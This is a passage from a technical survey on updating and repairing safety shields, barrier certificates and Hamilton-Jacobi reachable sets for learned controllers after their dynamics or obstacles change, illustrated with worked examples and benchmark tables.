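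The speed-up has two sources, which can be separated because the appendix gives the time for training from scratch inside the box in every case, even where the repair didn't need it. For the first obstacles in B1, B2 and the mountain car, this training took 173 to 222 seconds, 6.4 to 6.8 times as fast as retraining for the whole state space. That gain comes from working near the obstacle and doesn't require reusing the old certificate's network. Reusing the network saves more time when the linear program alone is enough. For the later obstacles in B1, the linear program took 10 to 12 seconds, about a twentieth of the time needed to train inside the box.

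Lv and colleagues also tried starting from the original certificate for every obstacle. This worked each time for B1 and B2, though the policy had to change for the first two obstacles. It never worked for the mountain car or the pendulum. For the first pendulum obstacle, the failed attempts at reuse took 254 seconds, and the last resort, training inside the box, took another 637. Repairs for the later pendulum obstacles took only about 85 seconds each because they could start from a local certificate trained for an earlier obstacle.

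The old proof still held outside the box in all four systems, but its network was useful inside the box in only two of them. An engineer facing a first obstacle can expect a repair to take between one and fifteen minutes, about as long as re-synthesizing a shield took in 2019. The savings are large when similar changes keep happening.

The repair is also sensitive to the size of the box. Lv and colleagues varied its margin for the third obstacle and recorded the repair times, without the final check at the border:

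| Margin, relative to the default | B1 | B2 | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| 0.8 | failed | failed | 8 s | 11 s |
| 1.0 | 11 s | 9 s | 12 s | 15 s |
| 1.2 | 17 s | 13 s | 95 s | 160 s |
| 1.4 | 92 s | 95 s | 403 s, after reuse failed | 863 s, after reuse failed |

A small box probably leaves the policy too little room to turn away, while a large one contains more states for the certificate to cover. The default margin was the only one at which the linear program alone worked for all four systems. For a new system, an engineer would have to search for a suitable box size, and each failed attempt takes time. Lv and colleagues suggest starting small and enlarging the box after each failure.

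The method also requires the plant's dynamics to stay the same and the initial set to lie outside the box, which rules out obstacles close to where the system starts. The system must never jump directly from one repaired box to another. Obstacles that are close together can be merged into one, but this requires a large box, where reuse is more likely to fail.

After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% below that of the original policy. Some of this loss is unavoidable because the system has to go around the obstacles.

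### Repair compared with shielding

Lv and colleagues argue that shields suit obstacles that soon disappear. If an obstacle stays, a shield has to correct the same mistake on every run, whereas a repaired policy no longer makes it.

To test the argument, they ran each system 200 times. With three obstacles, the results were:

| System | Total time for repair | Total time for shielding | Shield interventions |
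|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 95.7 s | 573.2 s | 1,354 |
| B2 | 115.4 s | 158.6 s | 389 |
| Mountain car | 379.3 s | 1,010.0 s | 2,360 |
| Pendulum | 1,101.5 s | 1,841.0 s | 5,789 |

The repaired policies also earned a higher average reward on every system. All their runs succeeded, compared with 97% of the shielded runs on B1 and 99% on B2.

These times are weak evidence about programmatic shields, because the comparison used dynamic model predictive shielding, a method Banerjee and colleagues published in 2024. That method simulates a possible recovery while the system runs, which takes much more computation than evaluating a programmatic shield's polynomial. However, a programmatic shield would need time for re-synthesis. Nobody has compared local repair with a re-synthesized programmatic shield on the same system.

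The two columns also measure different things. The repair time covers only the repairs and their verification, which happen before the system can rely on the new proof, while the shielding time is a total over the 200 runs. On B1, shielding takes about 2.9 seconds per run, so it takes less total time than repair for the first 33 runs. For B2 with two obstacles, repair takes less total time only after about 180 runs. A repair may not be worthwhile for an obstacle that someone will remove tomorrow, and Lv and colleagues say that their results don't demonstrate "uniform superiority over shielding".

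### Starting from the old safe set

The standard Hamilton-Jacobi calculation uses a grid of states and first treats every state outside the unsafe set as safe. It then works backwards in time, removing states from which no controller can avoid the unsafe set, until nothing more changes. The remaining states form the largest safe set.

After a change, an engineer can start the new computation from the old result, which is known as a warm start. In *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) prove that the new result is always conservative, meaning that it never marks an unsafe state as safe. It is also exact if the old result was too optimistic for the new situation, which happens when the unsafe set grows, the disturbances become stronger or the control becomes weaker. For the opposite changes, they guarantee only a conservative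 result.

The one-variable system from earlier shows both cases. With the motor limited to 1.2 and the unsafe set |x| > 3, the largest safe set is |x| ≤ 2.4 at g = 1.5 and |x| ≤ 1.71 at g = 1.7. Each backward step replaces the current boundary b with (b + 1.2)/g. If g rises from 1.5 to 1.7, the standard calculation starts at b = 3 and takes 10 steps to come within 0.01 of the new boundary. A warm start from the old boundary, 2.4, takes 8 steps.

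If g falls from 1.7 to 1.5, both calculations need 11 steps. The warm start still has an advantage because every set it produces along the way is safe to use, as its boundary grows from 1.71 to 1.94, then 2.10. The standard calculation's boundary shrinks from 3 to 2.8, then 2.67, and until the calculation finishes, its sets include states that no controller can keep safe.

A warm start can also get stuck. If the old result marks every state as equally unsafe, no action appears to lead to a safer state, so the calculation keeps marking them all unsafe even if some have become safe. The result is conservative but useless. Herbert and colleagues had to choose rather artificial starting points to cause this, and in practice they almost always recovered the exact answer.

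They measured the savings on a double integrator, which is a point mass pushed along a line, and on a quadcopter with ten state variables:

| Change | Standard start | Warm start | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger unsafe set | 6.4 s | 6.0 s | Exact |
| Weaker control | 6.5 s | 6.0 s | Exact |
| Stronger disturbance | 21.4 s | 7.7 s | Exact |
| Quadcopter, heavier and in stronger wind | 3.7 h | 2.8 h | Exact |
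| Smaller unsafe set | 6.0 s | 9.3 s | Conservative |
| Stronger control | 6.8 s | 6.1 s | Conservative |
| Weaker disturbance | 6.0 s | 11.7 s | Conservative |
| Quadcopter, lighter and in weaker wind | 0.68 h | 0.67 h | Conservative |

The paper reports that warm starts were 1.6 times as fast. This matches the average for the four exact cases, which is raised largely by one case, the stronger disturbance. The average over all eight cases is about 1.2, and the warm start was slower in two of them. Speed matters less in the last four cases, because the old safe set is still safe and the system can keep using it while the calculation runs.

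2.8 hours is far too long to wait in flight for an update after the quadcopter's mass rises by only 5%. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) reduced this kind of update to minutes. Like the 2019 study, they split the ten-variable model into two four-variable parts and one two-variable part. After a change in the wind, recomputing the safe set took 11,288 seconds. A warm start reduced this to 1,327 seconds, and adding a first pass on a coarse grid reduced it to 123 seconds.

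Most of that improvement comes from the coarse grid. With it, Herbert and colleagues computed the initial safe set in 291 seconds without starting from an old result. Reusing the old set therefore made the calculation only about 2.4 times as fast on that grid. Updates took longer in the full simulation, 207 seconds on average, because the computer was also running the simulator and estimating the wind. Splitting the model gives exact results only if the parts don't depend on each other in certain ways, so the method doesn't transfer to every ten-variable system.

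An old certificate can also serve as the starting point. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) presents RefineCBF, which improves a candidate barrier function, even an invalid one, by the same backward calculation. Every intermediate version is safe if the candidate is conservative, and each is less unsafe than the one before if the candidate is too optimistic. In principle, an engineer could give RefineCBF a shield's old polynomial after a change. The result would be a table of values on a grid rather than a new polynomial, so this approach would suit only small systems. If the change had made the old invariant unsafe, the engineer would also have to wait for the calculation to finish before using the result.

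*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) applies such updates to a simulated wheeled robot that discovers obstacles as it drives. Combining a separate safe set for each obstacle was unsafe, because a robot between two obstacles may be able to avoid each one only by steering into the other. Shields composed from stored parts can fail in the same way.

Recomputing the full safe set was too slow for the robot, and RefineCBF was fast enough only on a graphics card. A newer method, HJ-Patch, ran on an ordinary processor and kept the robot safe in 9 of 10 simulated runs. That is a good result for a robot that learns about obstacles only as it reaches them, but the one failure means that the fast update did not fully restore the safety guarantee. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, avoid the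 update by training one network in advance for many arrangements of obstacles, arguing that solving the problem again each time is impractical for a deployed robot.

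## Can a shield be prepared for changes in advance?

In every method described so far, the work starts after the change. An engineer who can guess what might change could do much of that work before the machine goes into service.

The simplest way to prepare is to build a library of shields, one for each expected situation. The heavier pendulum's shield took about ten minutes to build in 2019. At that rate, a library for twenty masses would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, and one for every combination of twenty masses and twenty lengths would take almost three days. Each further parameter multiplies the time again. If a pendulum's mass falls between two stored values, the pendulum also needs a shield with some margin. Several designs avoid building a shield for every combination, but each requires the engineer to foresee something different.

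### Proofs with symbols in place of numbers

The polynomial in a 2019 shield is valid for one set of parameter values, and its fifteen coefficients don't show how they should change with the pendulum's mass. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a proof in which the parameters remain symbols.

Their opening example is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x and moves at speed v. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2B) metres, so the train can still stop in time as long as

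x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

This is the invariant, and braking always preserves it. Accelerating for T seconds moves the train forward by vT + AT²/2 and raises its speed to v + AT. The shield therefore allows acceleration only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

Suppose the train moves at 10 metres per second, T is 1 second and A is 1 metre per second squared. With a braking rate B of 2 metres per second squared, the train needs 40.75 metres of clear track before it may accelerate. If wet rails halve the braking rate, it needs 71 metres, and the engineer only has to replace 2 with 1 in the formula. The proof holds for all positive values of A, B and T, so the engineer doesn't have to synthesize or prove anything again.

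A person builds such a proof with KeYmaera X, a program that checks each logical step and automates many of them. The program uses differential dynamic logic, which can describe a controller's decisions together with the differential equations of the physical system it controls. The proof treats the train's motion as continuous, so it doesn't depend on Euler's method and covers the time between control decisions.

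The earlier one-variable system, x′ = g·x + u with |u| ≤ 1.2, also has a shield of this kind. The program u = −(g − 0.9)x gives x′ = 0.9x for any g, and it stays within the motor's limit as long as |x| ≤ 1.2/(g − 0.9). For every g from 1.3 to 2.1, the set of x within this bound contains the initial set and excludes the unsafe set. Setting g to 1.7 gives u = −0.8x and |x| ≤ 1.5, the same shield that earlier had to be found by re-synthesis.

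A symbolic proof also restricts the network less than a robustness margin does. The fixed program that tolerates every g up to 2.2 confines the system to |x| ≤ 1 even when g is low, whereas the symbolic shield allows |x| ≤ 2 when g is 1.5. But someone has to find the formula, and the 2019 synthesizer could not have, because its search returns numbers rather than formulas.

### Bounds on unknown values

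An engineer can substitute a new value only after learning what it is. In a second version of the train, a command u produces an acceleration of θu + φ, where θ and φ are both unknown, so the shield uses bounds on them. If θ is at least θ_min and φ is at most φ_max, full braking slows the train at a rate of at least θ_min·B − φ_max, and the shield relies only on this guaranteed rate.

Suppose B is 2 and the controller commands an acceleration of 1. If θ lies between 0.7 and 1.2 and φ is at most 0.2, the guaranteed braking rate is 1.2 and the train might accelerate at up to 1.4, so it needs 64.9 metres of clear track. If measurements narrow θ to between 0.9 and 1.1 and lower the limit on φ to 0.1, the distance falls to 47.5 metres. If θ were known to be exactly 1 and φ exactly 0, the distance would again be 40.75 metres.

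Feng and colleagues require that tightening the bounds never makes the shield more restrictive. Otherwise, a new measurement could leave no safe action in a state that the shield had accepted as safe. The train meets this requirement because its guaranteed braking rate can only rise as the bounds tighten.

This approach works only if the unknown values stay constant during a run. If the brakes wear out halfway through a journey, the shield keeps the old, optimistic bound on θ, because it replaces a bound only with a tighter one. Even if someone corrects the bound by hand, it may be too late. A train moving at 10 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² can stop in 25 metres, so it is safe when it is 45 metres from the limit. If the braking rate drops to 1 m/s² at that point, the train needs 50 metres, and no shield can stop it before the limit.

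### From noisy measurements to sound bounds

An unknown can also be a function. In another version, the track's slope adds an acceleration f(x) that depends on the train's position. The engineer knows that f never exceeds F and that it changes by at most k per metre. At each position xᵢ, a sensor returns a reading ωᵢ that differs from f(xᵢ) by a random error ηᵢ. It follows that

f(x) ≤ ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ.

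The error ηᵢ in a particular reading is unknown, but its distribution is known. If the error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, it exceeds 5.2σ with a probability of one in ten million. Replacing ηᵢ with 5.2σ therefore gives a bound that is almost certainly valid. Averaging n readings reduces this allowance to 5.2σ/√n.

The best number of readings depends on how accurate the sensor is and how fast the slope changes. In one experiment, the sensor is poor (σ = 1) but the slope changes very slowly (k = 0.00001). With a single reading, the allowance is 5.2, which is useless because the engineer already knows that f is at most 2.5. Twenty readings reduce the allowance to 1.2, and a reading from 300 metres back adds only 0.003. In another experiment, the sensor is accurate (σ = 0.001) but the slope changes faster (k = 0.002). A reading from 300 metres back then adds 0.6, so it is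 better to use each reading immediately.

Each bound has a small chance of being wrong. The engineer limits the total chance of error for the whole run. Feng and colleagues call this limit the safety budget, and every new bound uses up part of it. When the budget is gone, the bounds stop improving but the shield keeps working. Feng and colleagues prove that, if the model's assumptions hold, the system stays safe for the entire run, however long, with probability at least one minus the budget.

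Zhu and colleagues estimate bounds on disturbances from a normal distribution, and disturbances will eventually exceed those bounds. Here the random errors affect only the measurements, and the budget limits how much risk these errors can add.

The guarantee would fail if the controller could choose readings based on their values. For example, a train that took twenty readings and kept only the lowest would underestimate the slope. The software must therefore decide which readings to combine, and how much of the budget to use, without seeing the values. It also can't reuse a reading at a later control step, because an earlier result may have influenced where the train went next.

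A separate neural network can learn to make these decisions. The proof doesn't depend on them, so a badly trained network can waste the budget but can't exceed it.

### Results for trains, a robot and an aircraft

Feng and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents on four simulated tasks. One train climbs the same hill on every run, and another travels a different track each time. A robot has to find a bridge across a river at night, using a short-range lamp. An aircraft has to avoid an intruder that may or may not be following the rules for avoiding collisions.

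They compared an agent without a shield, one whose shield tightens its bounds while running, and one whose shield keeps its initial bounds. The table gives the average reward after training, and the average number of crashes during training for the agent without a shield:

| Task | No shield | Bounds tighten | Bounds fixed | Crashes without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
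| Train, changeable slope, good sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train, steady slope, poor sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot and river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither kind of shielded agent crashed in these tests. Tightening the bounds recovered most of the reward lost to the fixed shield, except on the single hill, where it recovered about half. The robot with fixed bounds never crossed the river because it could never become certain enough of where the bridge was.

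In the river task, the unknown quantity is part of the safety requirement, so symbolic proofs can cover changes to the unsafe set as well as to the plant. In the aircraft task, the shield can conclude that the intruder is following the rules only when two independent pieces of evidence both suggest it. Each is wrong with a probability of one in ten thousand, which exceeds the budget of one in ten million per episode.

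A larger budget can lead to more crashes. With a 10% budget per episode, the train with the poor sensor crashed 124 times on average during training, or in at most about 3% of its episodes, which is within the budget. With a budget of 0.1%, there was one crash in three training runs, and with 0.001% or less there were none.

Running the shield added between 2% and 14% to the training time, or at most 2.4 milliseconds per step. Preparing it took human effort. Of the 32 statements to prove across the tasks, KeYmaera X could handle 27 automatically or with trivial hints, and an experienced user needs less than an hour for each of the other five. These figures exclude the time to write the model and find an invariant, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the skill this requires is not easy to acquire.

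### One stored shield for each obstacle

Obstacles are harder to describe with a few symbols because they can appear in any number and arrangement. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) splits the safety requirement into basic parts. For a robot that sees a small square around itself, the method divides the square into cells and computes one shield for each cell, as if that cell held the only obstacle. At runtime, the software combines the shields for the cells where the sensors detect obstacles.

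A 20 by 20 grid needs 400 shields this way. A library with a separate shield for every possible arrangement would need 2⁴⁰⁰, a 121-digit number.

To combine the shields, the software first keeps only the actions that all of them allow, which can leave a state with no allowed actions. Suppose a robot reaches a fork where it must turn left or right and cannot stop or reverse. The shield for an obstacle on the right allows only a left turn, and the shield for an obstacle on the left allows only a right turn. When both obstacles are present, there is no action that both shields allow.

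The software therefore marks the fork as unsafe. It then works backwards, as in the classical construction, and removes any earlier state left without an action. If the road before the fork has a side exit, the combined shield makes the robot take it.

The result is as permissive as a shield computed from scratch on the same grid. Corsi and colleagues prove this by requiring each stored shield to allow every action that is safe for its own obstacle. Any action that is safe for all the obstacles together is also safe for each one separately, so the first step keeps it, and only dead ends remain to be removed.

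Programmatic shields don't have this property, because each invariant depends on a particular program. Near the edge of two invariants, one program may keep the system inside its own invariant while taking it out of the other. But if both invariants belong to the same program, it keeps the system inside both, so their intersection is also an invariant, and the larger of the two polynomials at each state serves as the combined certificate. An engineer could therefore prepare one program with a separate certificate for each expected obstacle, as long as the program avoids all of them.

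### How fast the stored shields combine

The test robot has three state variables, two for its position and one for its heading. Corsi and colleagues prepared shields on three grids, using a personal computer:

| Size of a grid cell (position, position, heading) | Building the grid model | Computing the shields | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min | 3 min 12 s |
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.25 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s | 7 min 15 s |
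| 0.06, 0.06, 0.20 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s | 19 min |

They then ran 70 random navigation problems on each grid. Combining the stored shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. This was up to five times as fast as computing a new shield at every step, with the largest gains on the finest grid. The stored shields already rule out many unsafe actions, so the search for dead ends has fewer possibilities to check.

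The fivefold speedup is useful, but the method is still too slow for this robot. The model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a shield that takes one second to compute is ready ten steps late. A simulation can be paused during the computation, but a real robot would have to move more slowly or update its shield less often. The method includes a rule for keeping the old shield until a new one covers the robot's current state.

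The grid also limits the method to small systems. The coarsest grid has about 8,400 cells and the finest about 35,000. Adding a fourth variable with 30 values would increase the finest grid to about a million cells. An eight-car platoon has 16 variables, and even ten values for each would give 10 quadrillion cells. Grid-based Hamilton-Jacobi reachability has a similar limit, which *From Space to Time* (2025) puts at five or six state variables.

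All the combined shields kept the robot safe, though it sometimes got stuck. The proof assumes that the obstacles don't move and that the robot's dynamics stay the same. If a heavier load changed how the robot turned, the engineer would have to rebuild the grid model and all 400 shields.

### A set of candidate models

Sometimes an engineer can list the ways an environment might behave but can't tell which one is true. For example, an obstacle might stand still, move in a straight line or circle around. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) prepare a separate model for each possibility, each with its own controller and safety proof. At runtime, the controller takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model. When the observed motion contradicts a model, the software discards that model, which usually makes more actions available.

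Suppose the one-variable system has either g = 1.1, with the invariant |x| ≤ 2, or g = 1.7, with the invariant |x| ≤ 1.5. At x = 1, an action must keep the next state inside both invariants, so u can be anything from −1.2 to −0.2. If the controller chooses −0.8, the next x will be 0.3 if g = 1.1 and 0.9 if g = 1.7. Observing 0.3 therefore rules out g = 1.7. If the system returned to x = 1, u could then be as high as 0.9.

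The method keeps the system safe because any model that the latest observation doesn't rule out has correctly predicted the current state. The controller chose an action that was safe under that model, so the current state lies inside that model's invariant. Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe if one of the models is accurate and there is always at least one action safe under all the remaining models. The second condition can fail for the same reason as at the fork in the road.

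They also prove that the software eventually discards a wrong model if every state has a safe action that distinguishes that model from the true one, and the controller tries such actions often enough. The one-variable system doesn't quite meet this condition because no action can distinguish the models at x = 0, where both predict x′ = u.

Fulton and Platzer create the set by editing an existing model and its proof together. One edit adds a noise term to the plant's equations, then tightens the controller's conditions and changes the proof to match. This method reuses much more of the old proof than the 2019 synthesizer does. It could in principle run after a change, but they recommend using it at design time because updating models and proofs takes considerable computation.

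The main test uses a cruise control system to follow another car. An unknown factor multiplies the commanded acceleration. This factor stays constant during each episode but can change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while an earlier method by the same researchers, which assumes a single model, had 204. The new method also earned more reward.

The guarantee no longer holds if none of the candidate models is accurate. This could be dangerous in the published algorithm, which allows an action if it is safe under every remaining model. If the observations have ruled out all the models, the algorithm allows every action. An engineer who uses the method should check whether any models remain, and treat an empty set as a sign that something unexpected has happened.

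The software also never restores a discarded model during a run, even if a later change makes that model accurate. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models between tasks for a car that first crosses an intersection and then meets a pedestrian. This works when the engineer knows where the conditions may change. Feng and colleagues' method does not require listing models one by one, because a bound can cover a continuous range of values. It also tolerates noisy measurements that might otherwise cause the software to discard the true model.

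### Reachable sets that take the conditions as input

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can also be used to prepare for a range of conditions. Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, treat an uncertain parameter as an extra state variable that never changes. A neural network learns the safe set for every value of the parameter at once. After a change, the software gives the network the new value and immediately gets the corresponding safe set.

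In their example of one vehicle avoiding another, training took 1 hour and 15 minutes, hardly longer than for a single fixed value. They also simulated an engine failure that halved how fast the evading vehicle could turn. The vehicle collided when it used the old safe set but narrowly escaped when it used the updated one. The failure had already put it in a state where no maneuver could rule out a collision, and it escaped because the updated controller held off the collision until the engine recovered.

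*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with re-synthesis. It uses a neural network to keep a car within the edges of a track. The network's inputs include the shape of the track ahead, the road's friction and the strength of possible disturbances. The car's model has eight state variables, too many for a grid-based method.

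In simulation, the network kept the car within bounds on 11 tracks not used in its training, with friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. Its intervention rate was within 1.2 percentage points, and the car's speed within 0.09 metres per second, of the results with certificates computed specifically for those tracks. Preparing one certificate for many conditions reduced performance very little on these tracks.

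The filter also kept a full-size car within bounds in every test session, including some in which a professional driver deliberately approached the edge. This is stronger practical evidence than exists for the 2019 shields, which ran only in simulation, but the filter's formal guarantee is weaker. Sahin and colleagues call their network an uncertified certificate because its output only approximates the true safe set. They also measure the distance to the edge from the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the line without counting as a failure.

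A prepared network mainly reduces the delay after a change, not necessarily the total computation. In *HJRNO*, Li and Chen (2025) trained networks to predict the safe set for new obstacle shapes. For a simulated car and a single obstacle, one of their networks took 0.003 seconds and a conventional solver took 0.9 seconds. Preparing the network took about 20 minutes, so it saves computation overall only after about 1,300 different obstacles. Its average error was about 1%, which could still matter near the edge of the safe set.

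### Preparation compared with re-synthesis

| Approach | Changes it covers | Work before deployment | Work after a change | If the change was unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic proof | New values of chosen parameters | A hand-written model, and up to an hour for each difficult proof | Milliseconds per step | A person needs to write a new model and proof |
| Stored shields | Any combination of chosen requirements | 3 to 19 minutes for a three-variable robot | Up to a few seconds per step | New dynamics require rebuilding every shield |
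| Candidate models | Any listed model | A proof for each model | Checking each model at every step | No guarantee |
| Learned safe set | Conditions within the training range | 1 hour 15 minutes in one example | One or more network evaluations per step | The network still gives an answer, but it may be wrong |
| Re-synthesis on demand | Any change the engineer can put into the model, if the synthesizer finds a shield | Only the original shield | 4 to 10 minutes in the 2019 tests | The same work as for any other change |

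The times come from different systems and computers, so they show only rough orders of magnitude. The methods also give different guarantees. A learned safe set responds faster than a re-synthesized shield, but it is not proven safe.

The choice depends mainly on how predictable the changes are. Railway operators know that their trains will meet wet rails and steep slopes every day, so a few hours of expert work on a symbolic proof are soon worthwhile. A warehouse robot will meet obstacles in many arrangements, so stored shields suit it if it moves slowly enough. Re-synthesis is more useful for a one-time change, such as a new motor, because preparing for every possible motor would take longer than waiting ten minutes for a new shield.

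An engineer can also combine these approaches, for example by using a symbolic shield for changes in load and friction and re-synthesis for a new kind of obstacle. Re-synthesis then depends on someone noticing that a change is outside what the prepared shield covers, because the prepared methods detect this automatically only when the set of candidate models becomes empty. A network trained for friction between 0.4 and 2.0 still returns a safe set for ice at 0.1 without warning, and a stored shield keeps approving actions for a robot whose steering has changed.

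## How does a system notice a change and stay safe until the new shield is in force?

Re-synthesis begins when someone gives the synthesizer a new environment model. A technician who bolts a heavier load onto a switched-off machine knows about the change, can weigh the load and can leave the machine off for the ten minutes that synthesis takes. The machine then only has to restart in a state that the new invariant covers.

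A machine that meets a change while moving lacks these advantages. For example, a train isn't told that the rails are wet, and it keeps moving while the synthesizer computes a new shield.

### An outdated model can defeat a valid invariant

A programmatic shield relies on the environment model for both its predictions and its proof, so a change can make the predictions wrong even when the proof still holds.

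In the one-variable system from earlier, x′ = g·x + u, the old program and the invariant |x| ≤ 2 remain valid when g rises from 1.1 to 1.5. Suppose g rises but nobody updates the shield. At x = 1.8 the network proposes u = 0. The shield still calculates 1.1 · 1.8 = 1.98, which is inside the invariant, and approves the action. The real system moves to 2.7. The motor can push back with at most 1.2, so even at full force x goes to 2.85 and then to 3.075, which is unsafe.

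With the correct g, the shield would have predicted 2.7 and sent the program's action of −1.08 instead, and x would have fallen to 1.62. The program only multiplies the measured x by −0.6 and makes no predictions. An operator who suspects a change can therefore disconnect the network and let the program run alone, which is safe here for any g from 1.1 to 1.6. This reduces performance and only helps if it happens before the bad step.

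Newer shields have the same weakness. The shield in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) executes an action if the predicted next state stays inside a certified set, and the method treats the equations behind that prediction as exactly known. *LBA-CBF* (2026) concerns filters that use a barrier function to correct each action, and warns that an unknown payload, a gust or a change in tyre grip undermines them "exactly when safety matters most".

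### What prediction errors reveal

The obvious sign of a change is a gap between the predicted state and the observed one. In the example, the gap is 0.4x, which is 0.72 at x = 1.8 and 0.2 at x = 0.5. Without noise, a single step from x = 0.5 would reveal the new g long before the system was in danger.

Noise can hide the change. If gusts can move the system by up to 0.4 in either direction, only a gap larger than 0.4 proves that something else is wrong. A gust in the opposite direction can mask the change at any x up to 2, which covers the whole invariant. If the gusts are random, averaging over many steps would reveal the change, but that takes time. A good controller makes the change harder to detect because it keeps x small, and at x = 0.05 the gap is only 0.02. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise warns that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid.

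*LBA-CBF* speeds up identification with a bank of candidate models. At every step, it compares how well each candidate predicted the most recent W steps, so observations from before a change stop affecting the comparison once W steps have passed. A candidate that fitted badly before the change can therefore take over afterwards, which is impossible in methods that permanently discard a contradicted model.

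Some delay remains. Suppose the bank holds models with g = 1.1 and g = 1.5, the window is ten steps long, every step counts equally and x stays roughly constant. The correct model then has the smaller total error only from the sixth step after the change, and in the example above, one wrong approval was enough to lose the system.

A monitor can also test the certificate statistically, without identifying the new dynamics. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) reports a test in which random noise, added to one state variable from step 100 onwards, made a valid certificate invalid. The worst-case alarm rates were 100% for one version of the monitor and 81.5% for another. Such an alarm is a good reason to disconnect the network, but the synthesizer still needs equations for the new dynamics.

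### Repairing a broken assumption

A GR(1) specification lists assumptions about the environment and the guarantees the system must meet while those assumptions hold. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* treats a change as a broken assumption and then builds a new shield automatically.

In the first test, a controller pumps water out of a mine. The pump must run after the water has been high, and it must stay off after methane has appeared, because pumping could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action satisfies both guarantees, and the original shield has no defined behaviour.

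A checker compares each step with the assumptions. When one fails, the software pauses the agent and starts a repair:

- A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
- A synthesizer tests whether any controller can still meet all the guarantees.
- If none can, the synthesizer produces a strategy with which the environment would defeat the system, and the learning program weakens a guarantee to remove the conflict.
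- The synthesizer builds a shield for the repaired specification.

In the mine, the repaired specification requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane.

Proofs show that the repaired assumptions fit the observed behaviour, that some controller can meet the repaired guarantees, and that the new shield covers the current state. The original requirement is not restored, because the repair procedure weakens the guarantees until a controller can meet them. The 2019 synthesizer never relaxes the unsafe set, so it fails if the requirement has become impossible to meet.

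The researchers trained agents in a mine where the assumption held and tested them in one where it could fail. A run succeeds if it satisfies the repaired guarantees throughout:

| Controller | Success while the assumption held | Success after it could fail | Average reward after it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Network with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
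| Network with a repaired shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller for the repaired specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

The repaired shield cost the network little reward and did much better than the fixed controller, which met the same guarantees.

The second test uses the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must rescue divers and return to the surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumes that each step under water uses one unit of oxygen, but in the test, consumption doubles once the supply falls to 48 units. The repair allowed for the faster rate and dropped the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels. The submarine never ran out of oxygen with the repaired shield, whereas the static shield always failed.

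The rate of oxygen use happened to double while the submarine still had enough oxygen to surface from any depth. Under the specification's movement rule, the submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the maximum depth of 92. The remaining 48 units of oxygen last 24 steps at the doubled rate. If the change had come at 40 units, the oxygen would have lasted only 20 steps, and a submarine at maximum depth could not have surfaced in time. The old shield would have allowed the submarine to be that deep, because 40 units last 40 steps at the normal rate. The repair could then have found a workable specification only by weakening the oxygen guarantee.

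The paper reports no repair times, but it says the exchange between the learning program and the synthesizer could become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent. Unlike a simulator, a real mine can't be paused during a repair. At the fastest inflow in the paper's model, the water rises from the alarm level to its maximum in four steps if the pump is off.

The method also needs a finite set of discrete states, so it does not apply directly to a pendulum. For some assumptions, the checker can never confirm a violation. One version of the mine specification assumes that methane always clears eventually. However long the methane has lasted, it might still clear at the next step, so the checker can only issue a warning.

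### Estimating the new dynamics while the system runs

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) handles unknown values of gravity, mass, inertia, damping and friction. Its predictor is a weighted sum of functions that neural networks learned beforehand. The software repeatedly fits the weights to the robot's observed motion by least squares, a calculation small enough to run as the robot moves. The weights then describe the current dynamics, and neither the policy nor the predictor needs retraining.

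The predictions are imperfect, so the shield adds a margin, which conformal prediction derives from the size of past errors. With 99 past errors and a target failure rate of 2%, the margin is the 98th smallest error. An adaptive version changes the margin if the errors grow or shrink. The shield samples several actions from the policy and keeps those whose predicted next state is safe by more than the margin. If none qualifies, it takes the action with the best safety score, since there is no verified program to fall back on.

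The guarantee is statistical. If the margin covers the prediction error with probability at least 1 − δ, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ),

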